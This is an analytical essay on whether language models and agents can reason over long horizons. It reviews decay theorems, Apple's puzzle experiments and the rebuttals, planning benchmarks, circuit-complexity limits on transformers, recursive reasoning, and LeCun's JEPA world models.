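Two papers from February 2026 argue that autoregressive reasoning decays with length, no matter how simple the task is. *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Liao, 2026) defines a model's decision advantage as the probability of the correct conclusion minus the probability of its opposite, given the model's current state. Liao's theorem is that this advantage shrinks exponentially along a single chain. If each step keeps 99% of the advantage, it falls from 1 to 0.1 after about 229 steps.

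The exponential decline follows from the assumption that every step loses a fixed share of the information about which answer is right. Liao does not derive that assumption from how transformers work, and there is good reason to doubt it. A model that writes down an intermediate result can reread it, unchanged, a thousand steps later, as long as it still fits in the context window. The model may fail to use the result properly, but the information is still there. The theorem also excludes backtracking and outside feedback, which agents often use.

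Two of Liao's three sets of experiments are simulations without a language model. In one, an agent has to find a single correct sequence of actions by chance. In the other, an agent walks along a line, and the program reverses some of its steps at random. These simulations illustrate the mathematics but can't show that language models behave this way.

The remaining experiment used Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4o in TextWorld, a text-based game in which the player moves between rooms. Agents explored more rooms and went back and forth less when the software periodically reset them and removed repeated moves. However, the software reused a stored answer whenever an agent met the same room with the same available actions. An agent without the resets could therefore keep returning to the same rooms because it got the same answer each time, even if no errors had built up in its reasoning. Liao claims only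 that a single uninterrupted chain cannot continue indefinitely, not "the fundamental impossibility of long-horizon reasoning".

The other paper, *Limited Reasoning Space* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), treats each reasoning step as a point in a space of possible internal states. Random noise pushes the model slightly away from the ideal path, and each later step multiplies the deviation. If each step increases the deviation by 10%, it doubles about every seven steps, even without new noise. Eventually it exceeds what the model can tolerate.

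This problem is less serious because models pass written text from one step to the next, not only their internal states. If a slightly disturbed internal state still leads a model to write "7", that 7 is the same as it would have been without the disturbance. Writing can therefore remove small deviations, much as a digital circuit removes electrical noise by treating every voltage as a 0 or a 1. A disturbance large enough to change the 7 to an 8 does persist, but the model may notice the error later. Li, Wu and colleagues derive their limit for reasoning "without external correction", so it doesn't apply to a model that checks its work against tests.

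They tested their idea mainly on open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, such as Qwen2.5 and LLaMA 3.1. On Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems, success fell below 10% for solutions much longer than 20 steps. But problems with longer solutions are usually harder in other ways too, so this result does not isolate the effect of length. Zhao's comparison of the same opening steps in short and long tasks is much better evidence.

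Li, Wu and colleagues also built Halo, a system that estimates when a model is becoming unstable, has it summarise its reasoning and restarts it from the summary. With a 70-billion-parameter LLaMA model, Halo raised the success rate from 12.5% to 42.7% on Omni-MATH and from 18.2% to 76.4% on RULER, a test of long inputs. However, an existing method that shortens chains of thought reached 40.2% on Omni-MATH without restarts. Another table in the paper reports that a similar LLaMA model scored 76.8% on Omni-MATH with an ordinary chain of thought, which is hard to reconcile with the 12.5% above.

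If Halo's gains are real, they also show that the limit is not a permanent property of the model, since the same model gets further after a restart. Zhao similarly found that when Qwen3-8B received the correct value after step 24 and did the remaining 24 steps as a new task, its error rate returned to roughly that of a short task. But Zhao could supply the correct value because a program had already computed it. An agent that summarises its own work may copy a mistake into the summary and then restart from it.

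## Why do models fail when the same puzzle is made longer?

Puzzles that come in several sizes test the effect of length on a model better than olympiad problems do, because their rules and method stay the same as they grow. In June 2025, researchers at Apple used such puzzles to argue that reasoning models fail completely once a puzzle passes a certain size. Critics replied the same month that the tests were faulty.

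### Apple's four puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee et al.) uses four puzzles. The shortest solution to the Tower of Hanoi takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves for n discs, which is 31 moves for five discs, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers on a line swap sides by sliding or jumping forwards, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. In Blocks World, the player restacks blocks into a given arrangement. In River Crossing, which resembles the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, actors and their agents cross a river by boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.

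The researchers compared models with and without a long chain of thought. They ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet both ways and paired DeepSeek-R1 with its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. Each model attempted each puzzle size 25 times, using up to 64,000 tokens, and had to list every move for a simulator to check.

On the smallest puzzles, models without a chain of thought did at least as well as reasoning models and used fewer tokens. Reasoning models often found the right answer early, then kept exploring wrong ones. They did better on medium-sized puzzles, but both kinds of model scored zero on large ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, reasoning models began to collapse at seven or eight discs.

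Two other results seemed more damaging. The models wrote longer chains of thought as the puzzles grew, but near the size at which accuracy collapsed, the chains became shorter, even though the models mostly had plenty of tokens left. The models also still failed at about the same size when the prompt included the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping.

### Output limits, impossible puzzles and programs

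*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) is the best-known reply, and Lawsen credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. Lawsen argued that some answers were too long to write out. At about 10 tokens per move, the full list of moves takes 40,950 tokens for 12 discs and 81,910 for 13, and the 13-disc list exceeds the limit. Shojaee and colleagues dropped all sizes above 12 in a revised version of their paper.

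But the eight-disc puzzle takes only about 2,550 tokens to solve, and the models typically made their first mistake in it after about 40 moves. Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse comes well before the limit and suggests that models choose to stop early. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early could explain an unfinished list of moves, but not a move that breaks the rules.

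Lawsen correctly pointed out that six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three, and that the researchers had scored models as failing these impossible River Crossing puzzles. The paper's revised version leaves them out. But the models also mostly failed with three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 crossings.

The Blocks World instructions were also misleading. They asked for the shortest solution, but the simulator accepted any valid one. Finding the shortest solution is much harder, so models may have wasted effort on it.

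Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution to the 15-disc Tower of Hanoi, a list of 32,767 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 did this with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials to give precise figures. Shojaee and colleagues answered that such programs are probably in the training data, so writing one reveals little about reasoning.

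The programs are good evidence that the models knew the method, and the failed lists are good evidence that they couldn't follow it for hundreds of moves in a single reply. That would explain why putting the method in the prompt didn't help. In practical work, an agent can usually write and run a program when a procedure is this clear. The weakness matters more when nobody can reduce the next 200 steps to a few lines of code.

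### How sudden was the collapse?

The collapse on the Tower of Hanoi looks abrupt partly because each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves. Suppose a model gets 99% of moves right at every size:

| Discs | Moves | Chance of a flawless solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% |

This imaginary model goes from usually succeeding to almost always failing as the puzzle grows by four discs, even though its accuracy on each move stays the same. The success rate of a model that gets 99.9% of moves right would drop in much the same way, about three discs later. A steep drop is therefore weak evidence that reasoning stops working beyond a certain puzzle size.

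Shojaee and colleagues tested one version of this explanation by removing the randomness from how a model picks its tokens. DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed, and slightly sooner on the Tower of Hanoi. Unlucky picks were therefore not the main cause, but a model can still make mistakes when it always picks its most likely token.

But the real models did not have a constant error rate. If a model typically makes its first mistake after 40 moves with eight discs, a constant rate would mean it solved the five-disc puzzle about 58% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved that puzzle nearly every time. It also got past 100 moves with ten discs but failed before the 50th with 12. A person who understood the method would be as good at the first 50 moves of a large puzzle as of a small one. In Zhao's arithmetic experiments, models also did worse on the same opening steps when more steps followed.

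Length cannot explain why models fail at River Crossing. A model that gets 99% of moves right would complete 11 crossings 90% of the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically went wrong after about four. With six people and a boat, each on one of two banks, there are at most 128 arrangements, so a simple search program could try them all. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that models had seen few examples of this puzzle in training. If so, the models lacked a reliable method and did not check their moves against the rules carefully enough to make up for it.

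The main results still hold for reasoning models from early 2025. Those models failed at puzzle sizes well within their output limits, and their chains of thought got shorter when the puzzles became too hard. Neither result shows that the failures are permanent, and newer models have done much better on planning problems far longer than most of Apple's puzzles.

### From PlanBench to the planning competition

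A planning test gives a model a starting situation, a goal and a list of permitted actions, and the model has to find a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues introduced the best-known planning test for language models, PlanBench, in 2022. Its block-stacking problems have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps, yet early models failed most of them. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), Valmeekam, Kaya Stechly and Kambhampati reported that the reasoning model o1-preview solved 98% of these problems. It solved only about 24% of a longer set, whose problems needed 20 to 40 steps, and 53% of the original problems when the researchers disguised the names of the actions and objects.

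A much harder comparison followed from Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, including block-stacking with up to 477 blocks. Some plans exceed 1,000 steps. The models had no tools, and a separate program checked every plan. For comparison, three conventional planners had 30 minutes per task. The researchers then replaced every meaningful name with a random string, which makes no difference to a conventional planner:

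| System | Solved, ordinary names (of 360) | Solved, random names (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (best conventional planner) | 234 | 234 |

GPT-5 produced a valid plan of 1,729 steps, well over the 1,023 moves needed to solve the Tower of Hanoi with ten discs. That plan was exceptional and came from a lift-control domain, where similar actions repeat, but several models wrote plans of more than 200 steps. Gemini 3.1 Pro also reasoned at greater length when the tasks became harder. It used many more tokens on the versions with random names, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536.

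Recognising memorised domains can't account for much of Gemini 3.1 Pro's success. Its chains of thought show that it recognised four of the eight domains, including the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, even with random names. But with random names it solved seven fewer tasks in total across those four domains, and also seven fewer across the four it did not recognise.

The lead over conventional planners is smaller than it looks from the totals. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat Scorpion Maidu in four domains and lost in the other four, and the best of the three planners in each domain would together have solved 253 tasks. The planners also ran on a single processor core and often finished in seconds, while the models needed large amounts of specialised hardware. Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, and note that conventional planners remain far ahead at finding the shortest one. Still, few readers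 of the PlanBench results in 2022 would have expected a language model to compete with the planners at all.

### Bad choices at the start

A model can follow a plan perfectly and still fail because its first choice was wrong. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues isolated this problem by experimenting with networks of linked facts in which a path to the answer always existed and the software had exact information about where each link led.

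Researchers compared three ways of choosing a link. The first took the link the model scored highest, the second (beam search) kept several high-scoring paths open, and the third (lookahead) explored where each link led before choosing. As the required path got longer, accuracy fell quickly with the first two methods and more slowly with lookahead. The first two often started with links that looked good but led nowhere useful, and they rarely recovered from an early mistake. Lookahead recovered much more often, but every method failed when the researchers forced a bad first move.

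The researchers' own system, FLARE, searches ahead much as AlphaZero does, makes one move, and then plans again. With FLARE, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 often outperformed GPT-4o, a much stronger model, when GPT-4o reasoned one step at a time.

These experiments show that lookahead helps when the consequences of each move are known. They give weaker support to the paper's broader claim that better step-by-step reasoning, including from reinforcement learning, cannot produce coherent long plans. Gemini 3.1 Pro found long plans without any external search. In Sokoban, where pushing a box into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable, it solved 15 of 45 tasks, while the best planner solved 22. This gap fits the idea that models commit to moves too early. But the model was further behind in Rovers, a logistics domain, where it solved 16 tasks and the best planner solved 34, so committing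 too early is probably not its only weakness.

Real projects lack the exact simulator that FLARE uses. The online shop's engineer cannot run next month twice, once with each checkout, so she has to judge which one is likely to work out.

*The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tests this kind of judgement in more recent models. It sorts questions about long tasks into four levels, apparently by how much further work it would take to reveal the right answer. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 79.7% correctly when the answer was already in the record of the work, 57.5% when it could infer the answer from the record, 44.6% when the next step would reveal it, and 21.7% when revealing it would take more work. The average for all models fell from 62.3% at the first level to 21.0% at the last.

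More reasoning did not help GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 56.2% overall at its low reasoning setting and 56.0% at its maximum. In Sinha and colleagues' running-total test, by contrast, reasoning increased the number of correct steps from a handful to hundreds or thousands. A model evidently cannot always reason its way to a good early choice, though perhaps nobody could reliably answer some of these questions in advance.

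### Long chains of easy steps

Several newer tests try to measure the effect of length directly by building long problems from steps that models can already do. *LongCoT* has 2,500 problems in chemistry, mathematics, computer science, chess and logic. Each question is short and a computer can check the answer, but finding it takes tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens of reasoning through steps that depend on each other. At release, GPT-5.2 scored highest with 9.8%, followed by Gemini 3 Pro with 6.1%. Both models date from late 2025, so current models may do much better.

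Small errors at each step can produce low scores like these. On a 100-step problem, an error rate of 2.3% per step is enough to bring success below 10%. Not every failure comes from losing track, since Zhang and colleagues' recursive system did much better on the easier LongCoT-mini when it received hints about how to divide the problems.

*R-Horizon* links existing problems so that later ones depend on the answers to earlier ones. Models do worse on these chains than on single problems, but some of that drop is inevitable. A model that solves single problems 80% of the time would solve a chain of five only 33% of the time if it stayed equally accurate on each problem. Only a score below that would suggest that chaining makes the problems harder.

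Logical deduction allows more precise control over length. Alnegheimish, Ilieva and Kim, in *Reasoning Models Lose their Way with Long Deduction*, wrote problems in Prolog, a programming language made of facts and rules. For example, a rule might be that a parent of a parent is a grandparent. A problem's depth, which goes up to 22, is the number of deductions that depend on one another. Each problem has two possible answers, so a model that guesses will be right half the time.

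*Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) gives detailed results for what appears to be the same test. Most of the eight models declined sharply after depth 10. Claude Opus 4.7 kept up with GPT-5.5 to depth 12, dropped steeply between depths 14 and 16, and was close to chance at depth 22. GPT-5.5 stayed accurate until depth 16 and declined at depths 20 to 22.

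GPT-5 completed far more than twenty steps when Sinha and colleagues had it add up numbers, but their prompt specified every step. In a long Prolog program, the model also has to find the next rule to use. The text gets longer as the deductions get deeper, reaching 62,000 tokens for the hardest problems, so the results don't separate the effect of depth from the difficulty of finding things in a long text. The problems fit easily within the context windows, but the Prolog experiments limited most models' output to 64,000 tokens, which may have cut some attempts short.

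*SokoBench* uses very simple Sokoban puzzles to remove most of the searching, but reasoning models still did steadily worse once a solution needed more than 25 moves. The paper attributes this to errors that accumulate when a model has to produce the whole solution in one attempt. An agent that checks the board after each move has more chances to recover from mistakes.

In *UltraHorizon* (2025), agents have to discover an environment's hidden rules by experimenting, and runs in the longest version average more than 400 tool calls. People scored higher than all the agents. The agents used 2025 models, but the task is still a useful complement to puzzles because agents have to design their own experiments and abandon theories that turn out to be wrong.

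### How to tell the causes apart

A model may score low on a long task because it didn't know a method, lost track while applying one, or made a bad choice early. Researchers can separate these causes by giving the model a different kind of help for each.

If the model lacks a method, supplying one should raise its score, as the hints did on LongCoT-mini. If it loses track of the current state, a correct record of that state should help, but a method will make little difference. The MAKER system used such a record to get a weak model through a million Tower of Hanoi moves, while the much stronger models Apple tested failed at the same puzzle after a few dozen. If the model's first choice was bad, making the right choice for it will help, but a method for the later steps or a perfect record of them will not.

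### Easy questions and reliability

Models can also fail on a single step that a child could do. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) contains 544 easy questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, in 136 groups of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, and each got at least one answer right in every group. But their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all four variants. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4%, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026).

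The drop is about what one would expect from independent errors, since four answers that each have a 97% chance of being right will all be right 89% of the time. The models could answer these questions but did not always do so. Each question takes only one reply, so this tests reliability rather than length. But a long task contains many steps that are just as easy, and the agent has to get nearly all of them right or notice its mistakes.

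Extra reasoning is only a partial fix here too. Kelly and colleagues found that 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, where more reasoning helped much less than it did with text and symbols. An agent that works from screenshots might have to read a screen hundreds of times in one task. Ordinary screens should be easier than the exam, though, because the researchers built the exam from questions that at least one leading model had already got wrong.

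## Does the transformer architecture set a hard limit?

Failures on long puzzles don't show that every transformer must fail at them. Researchers have proved limits on transformers that answer immediately, but those proofs don't apply to transformers that can write out their reasoning first.

### What one pass can compute

A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers. In every layer, an attention step mixes in numbers from other positions in the text, and a second step transforms the result at each position separately. All positions go through a layer at the same time. A model with 80 layers therefore does 80 rounds of calculation whether the text has ten tokens or a million, though each round is bigger for a longer text.

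Computer scientists study this limit with circuits, networks of simple gates that combine 0s and 1s. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of some fixed depth can solve at every input length, with a number of gates that grows no faster than a fixed power of that length. The gates can compute "and", "or", "not" and whether most of their inputs are 1. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved that a single pass through a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰. Their proof shows that a fixed-depth circuit can compute each layer, and because the number of layers is fixed, the total depth is fixed too. The proof assumes that the model's numbers have about log *n* bits for a text of *n* tokens, which is enough to number every position.

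TC⁰ is larger than it may sound. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) notes that the class includes multiplication, division and sorting. These tasks are in TC⁰ because a circuit can do their parts in parallel.

Tracking a series of swaps seems to be different from tracking a light switch. Suppose five cups stand in a row with a ball under cup 5. Swapping the cups in places 3 and 5, and then those in places 1 and 3, brings the ball to place 1. The same swaps in the opposite order leave it at place 3. The order of swaps therefore matters, whereas for a light switch one only has to know whether the number of flips is odd. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, explain that following a long series of such swaps among five objects is as hard as any problem in the class NC¹. The same difficulty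 arises in following the values of variables in a program, or a chess game in which each move is written only as its starting and final squares.

For NC¹, circuit depth has to grow with the logarithm of the input's length. A circuit can combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the resulting rearrangements in pairs, and so on until one remains. A thousand swaps take about ten rounds, and a million take about 20. If the sequence is long enough, a model with a fixed number of layers has too few to complete every round.

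A text may have to be very long to reach that point. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) calculated in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that 32 layers are enough for problems of this kind with up to 107 items, and 80 layers for up to about 440,000. Each doubling of the length requires only about four more layers.

The limit also depends on the unproved conjecture that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹. Most experts believe it, but nobody has proved that even one problem with a reasonably fast algorithm lies outside TC⁰.

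### What written reasoning adds

A model that writes down the order of the cups after every swap needs to do very little in each pass. It reads the latest order and the next swap, then writes the new order. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much a model gains from a given number of written steps. In the table, *n* is the length of the input, and the last row comes from related work:

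| Written steps | What a suitable transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | No known problem that it couldn't solve without them |
| About *n* | Tracking swaps, but nothing that takes much more than *n*² time |
| Up to any fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems in P |
| Unlimited | Anything that a Turing machine can compute |

P is the class of problems a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³.

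The proof has the transformer imitate a Turing machine, which moves a head along a tape and reads and writes one symbol at a time. For each step of the machine, the transformer writes a token that records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction in which the head moved. The transformer keeps no copy of the tape, so to find the symbol under the head, it adds up the recorded moves to get the head's position, uses attention to find the last time the head was there, and reads off the symbol written at that step. An algorithm that takes *n*³ steps thus becomes a chain of thought with about *n*³ steps. A chain of polynomial length cannot take the model beyond P, because each pass through the model also takes only polynomial time.

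Merrill and Sabharwal's construction differs from real models. Its numbers get slightly more precise as the text grows. Its attention spreads its weight equally over the highest-scoring positions and ignores the rest, while real models use smoother softmax weights. It also bars a position from attending to itself and lets each layer rescale a chosen part of its input. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) removed the most important difference by proving that transformers with softmax attention can also imitate any Turing machine. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives a construction for low-precision numbers in which the number of layers grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. Going from a million steps to a billion would then take about 50% more layers.

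All these results assume that the model never makes a mistake and that its whole chain of thought fits in its context, and they leave out cost. Merrill and Sabharwal thought such long chains would probably be impractical for a large model. An *n*³ algorithm takes a billion steps on an input of 1,000 items. At one token per step, that would cost $50,000 at Claude Fable 5.1's list price. The Fermat run cost more than that, but an input ten times as long would cost $50 million.

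### Can training find the solution?

The theorems show that a transformer with the right connection strengths exists, but training may not find it. While preparing the tests for *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026), for example, researchers asked small models to write out swaps among five unlabelled boxes. The models got almost no steps right, so the researchers switched to four letters in numbered boxes.

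Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, studied a simplified model that already has every skill it needs. From the final results alone, it has to learn which skill to use at each step. They proved that the outcome depends on a ratio:

ρ = P(success if the model uses the skill at this step) / P(success if it doesn't)

On average, training makes the choice more likely if ρ is above 1 and less likely if it is below 1. If ρ is clearly above 1 for every correct choice, the number of training updates needed grows roughly with the square of the chain's length. A chain ten times as long then needs about 100 times as many updates, which is a large increase but far smaller than exponential growth would produce.

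The correct choice does not always have such an advantage. Suppose the model has to report whether the number of 1s in certain places of a 30-digit string is odd, and has to discover which places count. Any wrong selection gives the right answer half the time, whether it is wrong about one place or all of them. For a model that starts by guessing, ρ exceeds 1 by only about one part in 537 million. Barzilai and colleagues doubt that many real problems are like this, because a partly correct line of reasoning usually improves the chance of success.

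Training can also get stuck on a poor solution. In another of their examples, the prompt is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the model appends two digits. Appending 1 and 1 is always correct, while appending 2 and 2 is correct only if the prompt was 1. Let *p* be the probability that the model picks 1 at each step. If its first digit is 1, it succeeds with probability *p*, because the second must also be 1. If its first digit is 2, it succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)/2. Starting with 1 is therefore the better choice only if *p* is above one third. A model that starts below that learns to write 2s and succeeds only half the time, although writing 1s would always succeed. This may partly explain why Llama gained less than Qwen from the same training on Countdown.

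These examples don't show that any particular kind of useful work is unlearnable. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) points out that such proofs usually concern the hardest function in a class, not one that somebody wants a model to learn. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers* found a limit for models that learn from short problems, but that limit also depends on details of the design. Jiang and colleagues proved that a type of transformer that can apply its methods to longer inputs can imitate any Turing machine if it encodes how far apart tokens are.

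### The Sikkas' argument against agents

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, make the best-known argument for a hard limit on agents. In one pass over a text of *N* tokens, each represented by *d* numbers, attention takes about *N*² × *d* operations, whatever the task. On their computer, a small Llama model always used 109,243,372,873 operations on a 17-token prompt, whether the prompt was about renewable energy or an equation. They conclude that if a task needs more than about *N*² × *d* operations, neither the model nor an agent built on it can do the task correctly. News coverage went further, as in Landymore's *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds*.

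The argument is sound for an answer that must come from a single pass. But a model runs a new pass for every token it writes, so a longer answer gets more computation. One of the Sikkas' examples is listing every string of a given length. With two symbols and a length of ten, there are 1,024 strings, and writing them out takes about 10,000 tokens and therefore about 10,000 passes. The Sikkas add that a model cannot count the strings, but the count is 2¹⁰.

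The Sikkas' example of matrix multiplication does not work even for one pass. The usual method takes *n*³ multiplications for two *n* × *n* tables of numbers. A prompt containing both tables has at least 2*n*² tokens, so by their formula the model performs at least 4*n*⁴ × *d* operations, which is more than *n*³.

The Sikkas doubt that reasoning models escape the limit, for two reasons. The first is that each pass still does the same limited amount of work. That is true, but a computer's processor also does very little in each cycle, and Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem shows how small steps add up. The Sikkas' second reason, that models have far too few tokens for many complex tasks, is better and fits the Tower of Hanoi failures they cite. But developers can raise a token budget without changing the architecture, and MAKER made more than a million correct moves by calling a small model separately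 for each one.

An agent can also write and run a program to do the calculation. The Sikkas argue that an agent could not check whether a route through 20 cities is the shortest, because it would have to compare about 10¹⁷ routes. They get this figure by ruling out shortcuts, but a standard algorithm builds up the shortest route from the best routes through smaller groups of cities. It needs only about 400 million operations, which take an ordinary laptop a few seconds.

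The Sikkas concede that several models working together "can obviously achieve higher abilities". Most of their claim about agents therefore fails, because an agent can call a model as many times as it needs to.

### Context, memory and recursion

An ordinary chain of thought stays in the context window, so the window's size limits how many steps the model can take. Even a million-token window is small by computer standards. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it can hold at most about two megabytes of information.

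Many problems take a huge number of steps but need little memory at once. For example, a program can check whether a logical formula can be true by trying "true" and then "false" for the first variable, keeping only the result of each attempt. *PENCIL* (Yang, Srebro and colleagues, 2025) trained small models to mark finished thoughts so that software could delete them and keep the conclusions. On one kind of logic problem with ten variables, this cut the longest context from 151,661 tokens to 649. In theory, a model that deletes or summarises its work needs context in proportion to the memory a problem takes, not to the number of steps. If its context window can grow as a fixed power of the input's length, such a model can solve every problem in PSPACE, a class that includes STRIPS planning.

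*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) proves that no method that keeps all its work in one context can do better than this. The paper describes the bounded context as "a fundamental barrier to long-horizon reasoning" but also presents a way around it, in which the model calls copies of itself that can call further copies.

To see why recursion helps, suppose a model has to find the symbol in one cell of a Turing machine's tape after a billion steps. The answer depends only on that cell and its two neighbours one step earlier. The model can call three copies of itself to find those three symbols, and each copy can do the same, until they reach the original input. Each copy needs room for the input, the cell number, the step number and a few answers. The step number has ten digits after a billion steps and 19 after a billion billion, so the context barely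 grows when the number of steps is multiplied by a billion. An ordinary chain of thought would need room for every step. If its context window grows as a fixed power of the input's length, a recursive system can solve every problem in EXPTIME, the class of problems a computer can solve in exponential time.

Recursion saves context but not time. In this example, going back only 20 steps could take about 3.5 billion calls unless the system stores and reuses answers. The system also has to store unfinished calls outside the window as they accumulate. With only a fixed number of levels, recursion has no theoretical advantage over summarising. Recursion also cannot help a copy that has to read an input longer than its window.

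Yang and colleagues tested the idea on Go with a 4 × 4 board. They trained three small transformers on the same game searches and then tested them on longer ones. The recursive model reproduced 38.5% of the longer searches without an error, compared with 5.6% for a model that deleted its finished thoughts and 1.0% for one that used an ordinary chain of thought. On positions like those in training, the recursive model never needed more than 54 tokens of context, while the ordinary chain needed up to 16,356. Although it used far less context, the recursive model still failed at most of the longer searches. The theorem assumes that every copy answers correctly, but in practice a wrong answer can cause an error in the calculation that called for it.

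Notes and files also extend a model's memory, if they can grow. *When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?* (2026) shows this for recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time and carry a fixed amount of memory forward. A slightly larger network can replace any tool whose memory is fixed, but a single simple tool with unlimited memory lets the network compute anything a Turing machine can. According to *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026), how an agent accesses its memory matters as well as the memory's size. An agent that searches a file of 1,000 notes from the top each time will read about 500,000 notes over 1,000 searches, compared with 1,000 if it has an index.

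### Limits on every computer

Researchers have proved limits on what a transformer can compute in a single pass, assuming the conjecture about TC⁰ holds, and on systems with bounded memory. Nobody has proved that a model with written reasoning, tools and expandable storage is more limited in principle than any other computer.

Every computer has limits, though. No program can determine, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop. Other problems are solvable but take too long. Deciding who can win at Go, on boards of any size, is as hard as any problem in EXPTIME, so no algorithm can do it in time bounded by a fixed power of the board's size. This follows from the time-hierarchy theorem, which the Sikkas used against language models, and doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture. Some plans are also too long to carry out. The Tower of Hanoi with 64 discs would take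 585 years at a billion moves a second.

People face the same limits and usually manage with solutions that are good enough. The online shop's engineer only needs to fix one program, without finding the shortest possible repair or a method that works for every program. These theorems don't prevent an agent from doing the same.

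## Which alternatives to current architectures are proposed?

Nothing in theory prevents a language model with tools and storage from completing long tasks, so the case for a different architecture has to be practical. Supporters of alternatives argue that another design would learn from less data, make fewer mistakes or cost less to run. Some want to replace language models, while others want to add what they think is missing.

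### World models that predict in the abstract

In slides for a talk at Harvard, LeCun (2024) noted that a 17-year-old can learn to drive in 20 hours and that a house cat can plan complex actions. He thought machines lacked memory, reasoning, hierarchical planning and world models, which are systems that predict how a situation will change, especially in response to an action. He had proposed a remedy in a 2022 position paper, whose abstract Benzon reproduces in *Yann LeCun, A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. According to Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026), LeCun has since left Meta and founded AMI Labs, for which he raised a reported $1bn.

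Besides his argument about accumulating errors, LeCun objects to how generative models predict. AMI Labs holds that much of what a camera or sensor records is unpredictable, so a system should ignore those details. Suppose a camera films a ball rolling across a lawn. A program that predicts the next frame pixel by pixel has to guess the position of every blade of grass, which is impossible and unnecessary for catching the ball.

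LeCun's joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) has an encoder, E, that turns each image x into a list of numbers. A predictor, P, computes the next list from the current one and an action a. Training reduces the error

|P(E(x), a) − E(x′)|

where x′ is the image that actually followed. If training adjusts the encoder as well, the encoder can drop the grass and keep the ball. The error would also vanish if the encoder gave every image the same list, so designers add safeguards that keep the lists different.

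In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder on more than a million hours of video by hiding parts of each clip and having the model predict the encoder's description of the hidden parts. They then trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of robot-arm video. To plan, the program encodes the camera's current view and a photograph of the goal. It samples hundreds of possible movements, predicts where each would lead, keeps those that end closest to the goal, and samples again around them. After several rounds, the robot makes one movement and the program plans again from the new camera view.

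The researchers tested V-JEPA 2 on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in its training data. In 20 attempts at each task, it moved a cup to the right place 80% of the time and a box 65% of the time. Octo, a model trained to imitate human robot operators, succeeded 15% and 10% of the time. V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds to choose a movement, compared with four minutes for a planner that generated video of each outcome.

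But people had done the long-range planning. They supplied three photographs for each of these tasks, showing the object in the gripper, near its destination and in place. The program worked towards each photograph for a fixed number of steps, 18 in total. Assran and colleagues explain that as plans get longer, prediction errors accumulate and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially. LeCun, a co-author, had already criticized language models for accumulating errors. The exponential growth is the same combinatorial explosion that early planners could not overcome.

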